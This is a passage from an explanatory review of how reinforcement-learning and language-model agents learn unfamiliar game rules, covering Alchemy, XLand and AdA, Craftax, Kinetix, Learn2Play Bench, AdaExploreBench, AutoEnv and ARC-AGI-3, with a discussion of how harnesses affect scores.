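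The team compared these with two trained agents, V-MPO and IMPALA. V-MPO uses a Transformer for memory, the type of network behind most language models, while IMPALA uses a recurrent network, an older type. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Player | Score per run |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO, 3D game | 156.2 |
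| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scored only 4 points less than the oracle, so an efficient learner loses few points by having to discover the chemistry. With scores rescaled so that the random heuristic gets 0 and the ideal observer gets 100, V-MPO scored 8 in the 3D game and IMPALA scored −4.

### Why the agents failed

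The symbolic version of Alchemy replaces the 3D scene with a list of features, and the agent acts by choosing a stone and a potion. V-MPO scored no better in this version, so difficulty with vision or movement can't explain its low score.

The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth episode than in the first, because by then it knew which ones it needed. V-MPO's experiments gave it enough evidence to identify the chemistry, or nearly so, but it did not use this evidence, and its potion use did not fall. Wang and colleagues also compared its choices with those of two artificial players, only one of which assumed that potions come in opposite pairs. V-MPO's choices matched those of the player that ignored the pairs, even though the pairs never changed during training.

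The team then added the true chemistry to the agent's input, and V-MPO scored almost as well as the ideal observer in the symbolic version. It also did much better when the input listed the chemistries that were still possible. The agent could therefore use this information when it didn't have to work it out itself.

The agent also improved when it had to predict features of the game during training, such as how many stones and potions of each kind were present, though it received no extra information at test time. In the symbolic version, its score then approached the ideal observer's, and its potion use fell over the run. The original failure therefore came from the agent's usual training, not from a limit on what such a network can learn.

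Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a Transformer to predict the next observation and reward in symbolic Alchemy, using a million runs of random play, a thousandth of the number V-MPO had. Before each action, a search program used these predictions to explore possible continuations. With 100 search steps per action, the system scored 79.3, far below the random heuristic. With 500 it scored 161.8, and with 10,000 it scored 251.5, about three-quarters of the way from the random heuristic to the ideal observer.

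Random play therefore contained enough evidence to learn how chemistries work. V-MPO probably struggled because it had to learn this from rewards alone. However, the system's score depends heavily on how much computation its search uses for each move, and Pinon and colleagues did not test the search in the 3D game.

### XLand's worlds and rules

Alchemy varies one kind of puzzle, while XLand, a 3D environment from DeepMind, varies the terrain, the goal and the rules. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues extended XLand and used it to train AdA ("adaptive agent") in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

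A task in XLand combines a world with a game. The world consists of the terrain, the objects and their starting positions. The game consists of a goal, such as holding a black cube, and production rules, each with a condition and a result. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The player sees the world in the first person and earns a reward for every moment the goal is met.

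To make a game, the generator first picks the goal, then adds a chain of one to four production rules that the player must trigger to obtain the objects needed for the goal. It also includes up to ten distracting objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up an object the player needs and make the task impossible until the next reset. Finally, it hides some information, so the player may not know what a rule does, which object it involves or what has to happen to that object.

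Bauer and colleagues estimate that the system can produce at least 10^40 tasks, but it has only four shapes and three colours, so many tasks are the same puzzle with different objects. The single-player agent's training pool held 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The number of games is a better guide than the number of tasks to how many sets of rules the agent could encounter.

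### How AdA trained

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the team tried two ways to select better ones. In the simpler method, the agent and an idle player that takes no actions each attempt every new task ten times. The task is kept if the agent does well in no more than half of its attempts, gets varying scores and does not simply match the idle player.

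The other method is a version of Prioritized Level Replay, which favours tasks where the agent's reward predictions are most wrong. AdA's version keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring tasks and measures the errors only in the last episode of a run. Errors in earlier episodes may just mean that the agent is still exploring, whereas errors at the end suggest that it hasn't mastered the task even with practice. Under both methods, the selected tasks became more complex during training, although neither method used complexity as a criterion.

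Training runs had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each. For the first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent trained beforehand. The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps, which is over 400 years of game time. Training it and the smaller agent took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 devices. AdA's quick learning at test time depends on this practice, which would lower its score on Chollet's measure of intelligence.

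### How AdA improved with more episodes

The main test used 1,000 generated tasks with games and terrain that were not in the training pool. AdA played them in runs of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 episodes, and the team recorded its reward in the last episode of each run. To put the tasks on one scale, they divided that reward by the best last-episode reward of a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore means that AdA did as well as the copy, which may still be well below the best possible play.

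Scores rose with the number of episodes on over 80 percent of the tasks. The largest improvement came between one episode and two, but scores kept rising up to 13 episodes. In a separate test with two cooperating players, scores improved on nearly 90 percent of the tasks.

In this design, later episodes are no harder than earlier ones, because every episode of a run uses the same task and starts from the same state, apart from the direction the agent faces. An agent with its memory wiped would do about as well in its thirteenth episode as in its first, so the one-episode score serves as the control.

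AdA can also improve by remembering where things are and repeating a route, so a rising score in XLand may come from discovering a rule, remembering the layout or both. Alchemy rules out improvement from remembered layouts by changing the stones and potions. The team gives an example that includes both kinds of improvement, a hand-written task called Wrong Pair Disappears. The player has to hold a black cube, which doesn't exist at first. One hidden rule creates the cube, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. In short runs, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes destroyed the objects it needed. In longer runs, it found the right pair and then collected the objects by a shorter route.

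AdA also received the number of episodes remaining as an input, but apparently did not use it. Its first-episode scores were almost identical in runs of one and eight episodes, whereas an agent that planned ahead might give up some early reward to explore. The team notes that not giving up early reward may be the best strategy in XLand, or that training may have discouraged doing so by rewarding every episode.

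### The comparison with people

The team wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and recruited 100 people to play them. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rules. Because people would remember a task they had already played, each person played each task in only one run, of one, two, three, five or eight episodes. This gave about 19 runs for every combination of task and run length.

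The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with the number of episodes, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks. The claim that AdA adapts on a "human timescale" is based on this rate of improvement. Comparing absolute scores is less reliable. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, although they saw a much sharper picture than AdA did. Some tasks also depended on fine control, such as one in which the player had to combine eight objects on top of a narrow plateau without knocking any off. AdA could do this when it could see all the rules, but people could not.

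The team also used AdA's results on the hand-written tasks to choose the training settings for its best agent. AdA never trained on these tasks, but choosing settings this way probably made its scores on them somewhat too high. The team did not use the 1,000 generated tasks to choose settings, so AdA's results on those are better evidence that it adapts, though there are no human results for them.

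### What made AdA better at adapting

The team also trained versions of AdA that differed in one respect at a time, and tested them on generated tasks.

| What varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially with the larger of two models |
| Choice of tasks | Random, filtered or Prioritized Level Replay | Both curricula clearly beat random choice, and Prioritized Level Replay did best in long runs |
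| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory helped, most of all in long runs |
| Model size | 6 million to 265 million parameters in the Transformer | Larger models did better, most of all in long runs |
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, with or without attention, or Transformer | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt |

Attention lets a network look up particular moments in its past. Adding it to the recurrent network recovered most of the Transformer's advantage, so this ability seems to matter more than the rest of the Transformer's design.

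Most of these comparisons used one training run per version, which would normally be a serious weakness. But across five repeated runs of one version, the standard deviation of the median scores was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to about 1, considerably smaller than the differences in the table.

Larger models did better after the same number of training steps, but each of their steps took more computation. With the same total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million Transformer parameters and fell for larger models. Longer memory helped in both comparisons. The largest model also needed the smaller agent's guidance at the start of training, and without it did much worse than a model less than a tenth of its size.

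Variety in the worlds may matter as well as the number of tasks. When all the training tasks took place in one empty room, models with more than 42 million Transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones. With varied terrain, scores rose with model size up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that experiment. But the two groups of models had learned from different teachers, so terrain may not be the only cause.

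### XLand-MiniGrid

DeepMind did not release XLand, and few laboratories could have afforded AdA's training. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open version on a flat grid that can run millions of steps per second on a graphics processor. It keeps XLand's hidden goals and production rules. In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, which the agent must then place beside a green circle. If the agent puts the purple square beside a yellow circle instead, the task becomes impossible until the next reset. The objects move to random positions at each reset, so remembering a route is less useful than in XLand.

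The library comes with four collections of at least a million sets of rules each, from "trivial", where no production rules lead to the goal, to "high", with up to 18 rules. Nikulin and colleagues trained a recurrent agent that was much simpler than AdA and had no curriculum, and measured its total reward over 25 episodes on each of 4,096 tasks. On the "high" collection, the agent was still far from the best possible result after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had.

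Researchers still use the library to test new training methods. *ARM-FM* (2025) tests how well its agents generalise on 1,000 tasks from the "medium" collection. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the simulator's hidden rules to compute the exact sequence of subgoals for each task, then turns that sequence into text targets for training. The idea resembles the prediction tasks that helped V-MPO in Alchemy.

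### Craftax

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built *Craftax*, which offers a much richer world but less control over its rules. They first rewrote Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, as Craftax-Classic, which runs about 250 times faster. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights enemies and tries to complete 22 achievements in a newly generated world. An agent trained with PPO on Craftax-Classic earned about 90 percent of the maximum reward after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes.

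That average can hide failure at the hardest tasks, since an agent that never found a diamond would miss only one of the 22 achievements. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a PPO agent with ten times as much training completed almost every achievement but collected a diamond in only 35.0 percent of 10,000 episodes. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports results for each goal using another method. After a billion steps, its agent could make a stone pickaxe 91 percent of the time and an iron one 0 percent of the time. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewarded its agent only for exploration, not for achievements. The agent still completed more achievements than agents using three older exploration methods.

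The full version of Craftax adds nine floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. One of its designers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in one attempt. The agents tested in 2024 made little progress in a billion steps, which would take a person over six years to play. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) still describes the game as challenging for expert human players.

Full Craftax also contains a small test of in-context adaptation. The effects of its coloured potions change at random in every episode, so the agent has to try them and remember the results. The total reward also depends on fighting, finding food and exploring, so a low score is only weak evidence that the agent failed to learn the potions. Comparing it with the score in a version that labels the potions would help isolate the effect of learning them.

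### Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tests a different kind of adaptation, in which the agent's weights change. It generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent can see everything that matters, so it needs no memory.

After 5 billion steps on generated puzzles, the agent solved most of the small hand-made puzzles it had never seen and some of the medium ones, but it improved only slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Training on a particular puzzle usually worked much better when it started from this agent than when it started from scratch. In one puzzle, a car has to back away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on that puzzle never reached the goal in a billion steps. The agent already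 trained on generated puzzles succeeded in about 5 percent of its first attempts and became reliable after a little more training. Such cases occurred in only 2 of the 74 hand-made puzzles.

Prioritized Level Replay worked well for AdA, but in Kinetix it was no better than choosing puzzles at random, so the team selected them by learnability instead. A curriculum that works with one generator may therefore fail with another.

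### Outside the training range

None of these experiments tested a trained agent on a game from a different generator. Even the hand-written tasks may be ones that the generator could have produced. AdA's 30 hand-written tasks use the same shapes, colours and types of rule as its training tasks, and Matthews and colleagues note that their generator could in principle have produced all 74 hand-made puzzles. Success on such tasks shows that an agent can handle unusual combinations of familiar parts.

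In a stricter test, Nikulin and colleagues removed some types of goal from training and then tested the agent on them. It did much worse on the new types in all four collections, including the trivial one. The agent was weak, so a better one might do well. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reserves four types of grid task for testing, instead of just changing the layouts, but all its tasks share the same format and seven-by-seven view.

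AdA did go beyond its training in one respect. It had practised runs of up to six episodes but kept improving up to 13 before levelling off. When the team trained a version on runs of up to 24 episodes and lengthened its memory to match, it continued to improve in runs lasting more than half an hour.

A few of the hand-written tasks required methods that AdA had rarely or never needed in training. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching them destroys them, so the player must push them with a third object. People could solve this, but neither AdA nor the copy trained further on the hand-written tasks could. The team then let AdA watch through its own camera while an expert human player completed the task in the first episode. AdA still failed, although similar demonstrations had helped it with short navigation tasks.

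## Language-model agents over repeated episodes

AdA adapted to new games within minutes because it had trained on a pool of billions of generated tasks. Language models usually start a test game without such practice, though they bring general knowledge from their training text. Their weights stay fixed during a run, so they can keep what they learn only in their context or in files that the harness stores.

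### Twenty games with invented rules

Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, consists of 20 text games. People wrote each game as a template, and a program fills in the layout, the characters and the details of its hidden rule. On each turn, the agent reads a description of the situation and picks from a list of valid actions. The agent is told its goal but not the rules, and the same choices always lead to the same results.

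In the ten games that repeat one instance, the agent can build up a map or a list of recipes. In GemForge, for example, the agent combines ingredients into gems and then fuses gems into more valuable ones. In the ten games that redraw the instance, only the rule carries over. In SynergyCorp, for example, the agent has to please a series of different bosses, but the features of a boss's desk always predict which actions will work.

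A run lasts ten episodes in the five hardest games and five episodes in the rest. Each of the hardest games counts three times as much as each of the others, so the two groups contribute equally to the overall score.

Each score is a percentage of a reference score. The reference is exact in 14 games and estimated in four, three of which are hard games. Those four games carry a third of the total weight. A wrong estimate changes every agent's score in that game by the same proportion, so it can't change the ranking within the game, but it does change how much the game contributes to the average.

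The main evaluation used one seed for each of the 20 templates, so it tested agents on only 20 sets of hidden details. Different seeds might have favoured a different agent. The paper lists the seeds, so anyone with the code could train on the same games.

### Scores and gains

The table shows some of the results. OpenCode is an open-source harness that gives a model a command line and file tools. Claude Code and Codex are the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models.

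| Player | Harness | Best score | Mean score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
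| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| Best person in each game | – | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average person | – | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Of the eleven models that used OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean score and Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest learning gain. The evidence for the first result is much stronger. Judging by the published standard deviations, Opus 5.5's lead of 9.9 points over Qwen in mean score is more than four standard errors. Qwen's lead of 2.2 points in learning gain is less than one standard error, so it is unclear which of the top models improved most.

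The game logs show some of the differences behind these numbers. In Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king. GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five episodes, although the king had sometimes rejected the dish in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and concluded that sourness didn't matter. It then ruled out temperature before testing saltiness.

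An agent that has learned a game's rules may still score poorly because it plans badly. In one run of Haunted Inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly noted which guests could not be neighbours and which rooms were dangerous for which guests. It then gave each guest the first room that worked, which left no safe room for the last guest.

### Full records or summarised lessons

Li and colleagues also tested simpler harnesses that prompt the model for one action at a time and differ in what they carry over between episodes. One keeps nothing, and another keeps the full record of earlier episodes, dropping the oldest only when the record no longer fits in the context. Reflexion has the model write short lessons after each episode, and ReasoningBank collects reusable lessons about how to reason. Agent Workflow Memory stores sequences of actions only from successful episodes. EvoTest rewrites the agent's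 instructions and a small program that extracts the game state.

Each cell gives the mean score, with the learning gain in brackets.

| What carries over | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 (+0.3) | 36.6 (−5.1) | 30.5 (−0.1) |
| Full record | 48.0 (+16.9) | 48.2 (+11.4) | 37.3 (+5.9) |
| Reflexion | 40.4 (+14.8) | 48.8 (+11.6) | 34.4 (+3.6) |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 (+8.3) | 45.3 (+12.3) | 32.5 (−0.4) |
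| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 (+4.8) | 37.8 (+0.7) | 28.9 (−2.9) |
| EvoTest | 48.0 (+1.8) | 51.3 (+9.4) | 31.8 (+7.4) |
| OpenCode | 50.2 (+17.1) | 53.8 (+21.3) | 22.3 (+9.2) |

Keeping the full record often worked better than summarising it. Among the simpler harnesses, it had the highest mean score (44.5) and gain (11.4), averaged over the three models. However, EvoTest's average mean score was only 0.8 points lower, and Reflexion's average gain was only 1.4 points lower. With Opus 5, both methods beat the full record on mean score. Agent Workflow Memory did little better than no memory, probably because failed attempts are often the best evidence about a hidden rule.

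Summaries can turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In GemForge, an agent using EvoTest tried one fusion of two gems, which failed. Its rewritten instructions then prohibited fusing any gems of that tier or the next, including many combinations it had never tested. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes. An Opus 5 agent in OpenCode made the same mistake even though it still had its earlier episodes available. It gave up on a whole class of fusions after a failure and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791.

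Full records also take up a lot of space. With Kimi K3, the harness that kept them read 1.26 million tokens per episode, compared with 0.14 million for EvoTest. These runs lasted at most ten episodes. In a run of several hundred, most of the record would not fit in the context, so the agent would need summaries or a way to search the record.

The learning gain poorly reflects EvoTest's results with Kimi K3. EvoTest tied with the full-record agent on mean score, 16 points above the agent with no memory, but its gain was only 1.8. It may have learned early, which the gain largely does not capture. Its state-extracting program could also have helped within single episodes, without any learning from earlier ones.

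### Redrawn instances

The table compares learning slopes on the ten redrawn games with those in the repeated-instance version that Li and colleagues used as a control. The slopes are in points per episode, over ten episodes.

| Agent | Same instance | Redrawn instances | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 | 2.15 |
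| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 | 1.73 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | −0.19 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 | −0.41 |

Redrawing the instance slowed learning for most agents, and for four of them the slope fell by more than a third. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance, since each agent had only three runs per game. Sonnet 5 had the steepest slope when the instance repeated but nearly the shallowest when it changed.

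In a late episode of SynergyCorp, three agents faced the same bosses with a limit of 30 actions. Opus 5 drew on what it had learned about desks to choose a good action for most bosses immediately, and scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action on each new boss to find out what worked, and scored 84. Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

### Comparison with people

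The best human player in each game reached a higher peak, on average, than any agent. This comparison favours people because it selects the top player, while an agent's best score is an average over three runs. If players' peak scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 25 players would be about 20 points above the average. The average person reached a peak of 43.6, lower than every agent in the study except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

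Choosing people by their peak score also makes their learning hard to judge. In PrimordialSoup, the selected player had a perfect score in the first episode, so they had no room to improve. In some games, the agents had an advantage because they could write programs, while the students played without code or AI tools. In Model Auditor, where the player has to predict the output of an unknown machine, Opus 5 used code to solve for the machine's coefficients and scored 100.

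Li and colleagues attribute the higher human peaks to exploration. They compared the three best people in each fixed game with Opus 5 agents using the six simpler harnesses. People varied their actions more from one episode to the next, with a similarity of 0.54 between consecutive action sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for agents. After a fall in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases (33 percent) and agents in 52 of 238 (22 percent), but with so few human cases the difference could be chance. Some of the agents also had no memory, so they couldn't deliberately try something new.

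### Rules that change without notice

Unlike in Learn2Play Bench, the rules in AdaExploreBench, the benchmark of simulated decisions in finance, healthcare and other fields, change partway through a run. Wang and colleagues generate each rule from one of four families. An additive rule sums the effects of several factors. A conjunctive rule requires every condition to hold, a disjunctive rule requires at least one, and a lexicographic rule checks the factors in order of priority. The agent knows the four families but not which one applies, which factors matter or whether the rule will change.

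The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly optimal choices, and random play scores 0. Change recognition measures how well an agent can describe what changed in the rule.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Test cases invented | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
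| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% |

Agents scored higher when they could still see completed cases, and inventing more test cases would probably not be enough to replace that evidence. Requiring agents to invent test cases before every batch raised the average number of test cases from 33.9 to 53.8 but lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. The 33.9 average matches that of the six weaker models, so this comparison apparently left out Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, which might have made better use of the extra test cases.

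Among the six models that did clearly better than chance before the change, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, their accuracy was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. Many agents seem not to have noticed the change, since in 36 percent of the relevant runs the agent gave the same description of the rule before and after it.

The agents were better at detecting that a new factor had replaced an old one than that a familiar factor's effect had reversed. In 17.7 percent of runs, they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, and the opposite happened in 4.1 percent. The scoring may explain part of this, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it identified the correct direction of the effect both before and after the change.

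The test of whether agents can name the relevant factors has a similar weakness. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.5 percent on it after inventing an average of five test cases, only slightly below GPT-6 Luna's 56.7 percent. Llama found 85 percent of the true factors by naming a great many, but only 38 percent of those it named were correct. Llama's calibrated accuracy of 8.1 percent better reflects how little it had learned.

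### Environments written by a language model

A benchmark with 20 hand-written games covers only the kinds of rules its designers thought of. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the environments. The system starts from a theme and drafts a description of the world and its rules, then coding agents turn the description into a program that can generate and check its own instances. Each environment cost $4.12 on average.

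The environments then had to pass three checks. The first two removed environments that crashed or couldn't reliably produce valid instances. In the third, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 both played, and the team discarded any environment on which the weaker model consistently won. Of 100 themes, 65 survived, and the team selected 36 environments with 358 instances. The third check removes games with nearly random rewards, but it would also remove a fair game that the weaker model is better at. This makes the final benchmark more likely to agree with the usual ranking of models.

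In November 2025, the seven models tested scored between 12 and 49 percent, with OpenAI's o3 highest. Those models are now old, but one finding is still useful to benchmark designers. In eight environments, the words contradict the rules, so that poison might restore health and water reduce it. Models scored higher in these than in the ordinary environments, at 40.7 percent against 34.9. But when the team reversed only the wording of ordinary environments, scores fell by 68.8 percent, which shows that misleading words do make a game harder. The eight environments were probably simpler in other ways, so the first comparison alone would have wrongly suggested that misleading words make a game easier.

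AutoEnv is mainly meant for comparing ways of learning. Zhang and colleagues tested methods in which Claude 4 Sonnet studies an agent's past games and rewrites the agent's instructions or code, for up to ten rounds. On six environments, the best of eight methods raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 35.0 to 43.0 percent. On all 36 environments, the best of four methods raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 39.4 to 42.4 percent.

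The team concludes that any single method becomes less useful as environments grow more diverse. The fall from 8 points to 3 is weak evidence for this, because the model and the number of methods changed along with the number of environments. A graph in the paper shows the average gain shrinking steadily as environments are added, but it adds them from largest gain to smallest, so the average had to shrink.

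The results for individual environments are better evidence that no method suits every task. In one environment, DeepSeek's score ranged from 52 to 89 percent depending on the method, and the lowest was 10 points below its score without learning. Choosing the best of the four methods for each environment would have raised Gemini's average to 47.8 percent. That figure somewhat overestimates what an agent could achieve, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores also selects for luck. In all of these experiments, the improvement depends on both Claude's advice and the model that plays.

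### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of an action

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the best-known test of learning in unfamiliar games. Its games are made by hand, and each has several levels. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the benchmark scores each level by comparing the number of actions the agent took with the number taken by people new to the game. An agent scores 100 percent only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Actions used to explore count too, so if people finish a level in 50 actions and an agent uses 200 to find out how it works, the agent loses credit even if it plays perfectly afterwards. Time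 spent thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

When the test appeared, the best verified score on its unpublished, semi-private games was 0.51 percent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78 percent. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another.

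The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

ARC Prize reported both kinds of score in September, after a dispute over the summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed old context. The official harness had discarded that reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new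 settings. ARC Prize replied that official scores use one set-up without company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

On December 4, ARC Prize released its results for the year, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, summarises.

| Model | Tested | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
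| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 20 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon with the standard harness, but only 2.5 points higher with the provider adapter. With the adapter, both models score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for different amounts of reasoning. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With the provider adapter, it stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 percent over the same range. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the same things again, so extra effort helps it much more. With the standard harness, higher effort also lowered the cost of the whole test from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because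 the model finished the games in fewer actions.

Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down the rules of a game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. Another harness, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model do something similar. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against all events so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.33 percent with the official one. Part of that increase came from rerunning games. The system first ran the model at a lower effort, then reran any game with a score below 80 percent at maximum effort and kept the better result. Harness designers also have access to the public games, so a score on them is weaker evidence of learning than one on the semi-private games.

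Smaller models can also learn these games from notes. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a compressed open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agents tested their guesses with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the winner of the competition's paper prize gave the model a complete history of its observations and actions and let it search that history with code. This could solve the problem of full records that are too long for the context, since the agent reads only the parts it needs.

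### Measuring the speed of learning

Scores at a single point don't show how quickly an agent got there. EdgeBench, which follows agents' scores over time, describes the learning curve with a formula:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. If S_max is 80, t_mid is four hours and β is 1, the formula gives a score of 16 after one hour, 40 after four and 64 after sixteen. If t_mid falls to two hours, the agent reaches each of these scores in half the time.

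EdgeBench reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. But the formula always gives a score of zero at time zero, so it has no term for what the agent knew at the start. An agent that already knows half the rules will score well almost immediately, and its fitted curve will have a very short t_mid. A newer model may therefore appear to learn faster only because its training data covered more of the task. Comparing curves on games with invented rules, or subtracting the results of an agent with wiped memory, would help separate learning speed from prior knowledge.

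### Does the score belong to the model or the harness?

In Learn2Play Bench, moving Claude Opus 5 from the OpenCode harness to Claude Code raised its mean score by 8.5 points, putting it slightly ahead of the newer Opus 5.5 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13.7 points by moving from OpenCode to Codex. It ranked seventh of eleven models by mean score in OpenCode, but its Codex score would have ranked third among them. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness made a difference of 30 to 48 points, about as much as several months of model progress.

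A learning score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Testing every model in the same harness doesn't separate the two, because a harness may suit some models better than others. In the comparison of memory methods, OpenCode gave the highest mean scores for Kimi K3 and Opus 5, but GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode (22.3) than with no memory (30.5). Li and colleagues write that OpenCode beats the simpler methods when the model is the same, but this is true only of the two stronger models. They attribute the success of Claude Code and Codex to companies training their models in their own harnesses and designing the harnesses around their models.

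Someone choosing a product needs the model's score in the harness they would use. That harness may also cost less to run. For example, Opus 5 cost an estimated $0.65 per episode in Claude Code and $2.57 in OpenCode. To compare the models themselves, testers need several harnesses and should report whether the ranking stays the same across them.

A model can also score higher in a better harness without learning better, since Claude Code and Codex might help it calculate or plan within a single episode. The learning gains did rise, by 5.8 points for Opus 5 and 7.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the increase for Opus 5 is less than two standard errors. The study didn't test OpenCode, Claude Code or Codex with memory wiped between episodes, so its results can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the memory.

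### Control and realism

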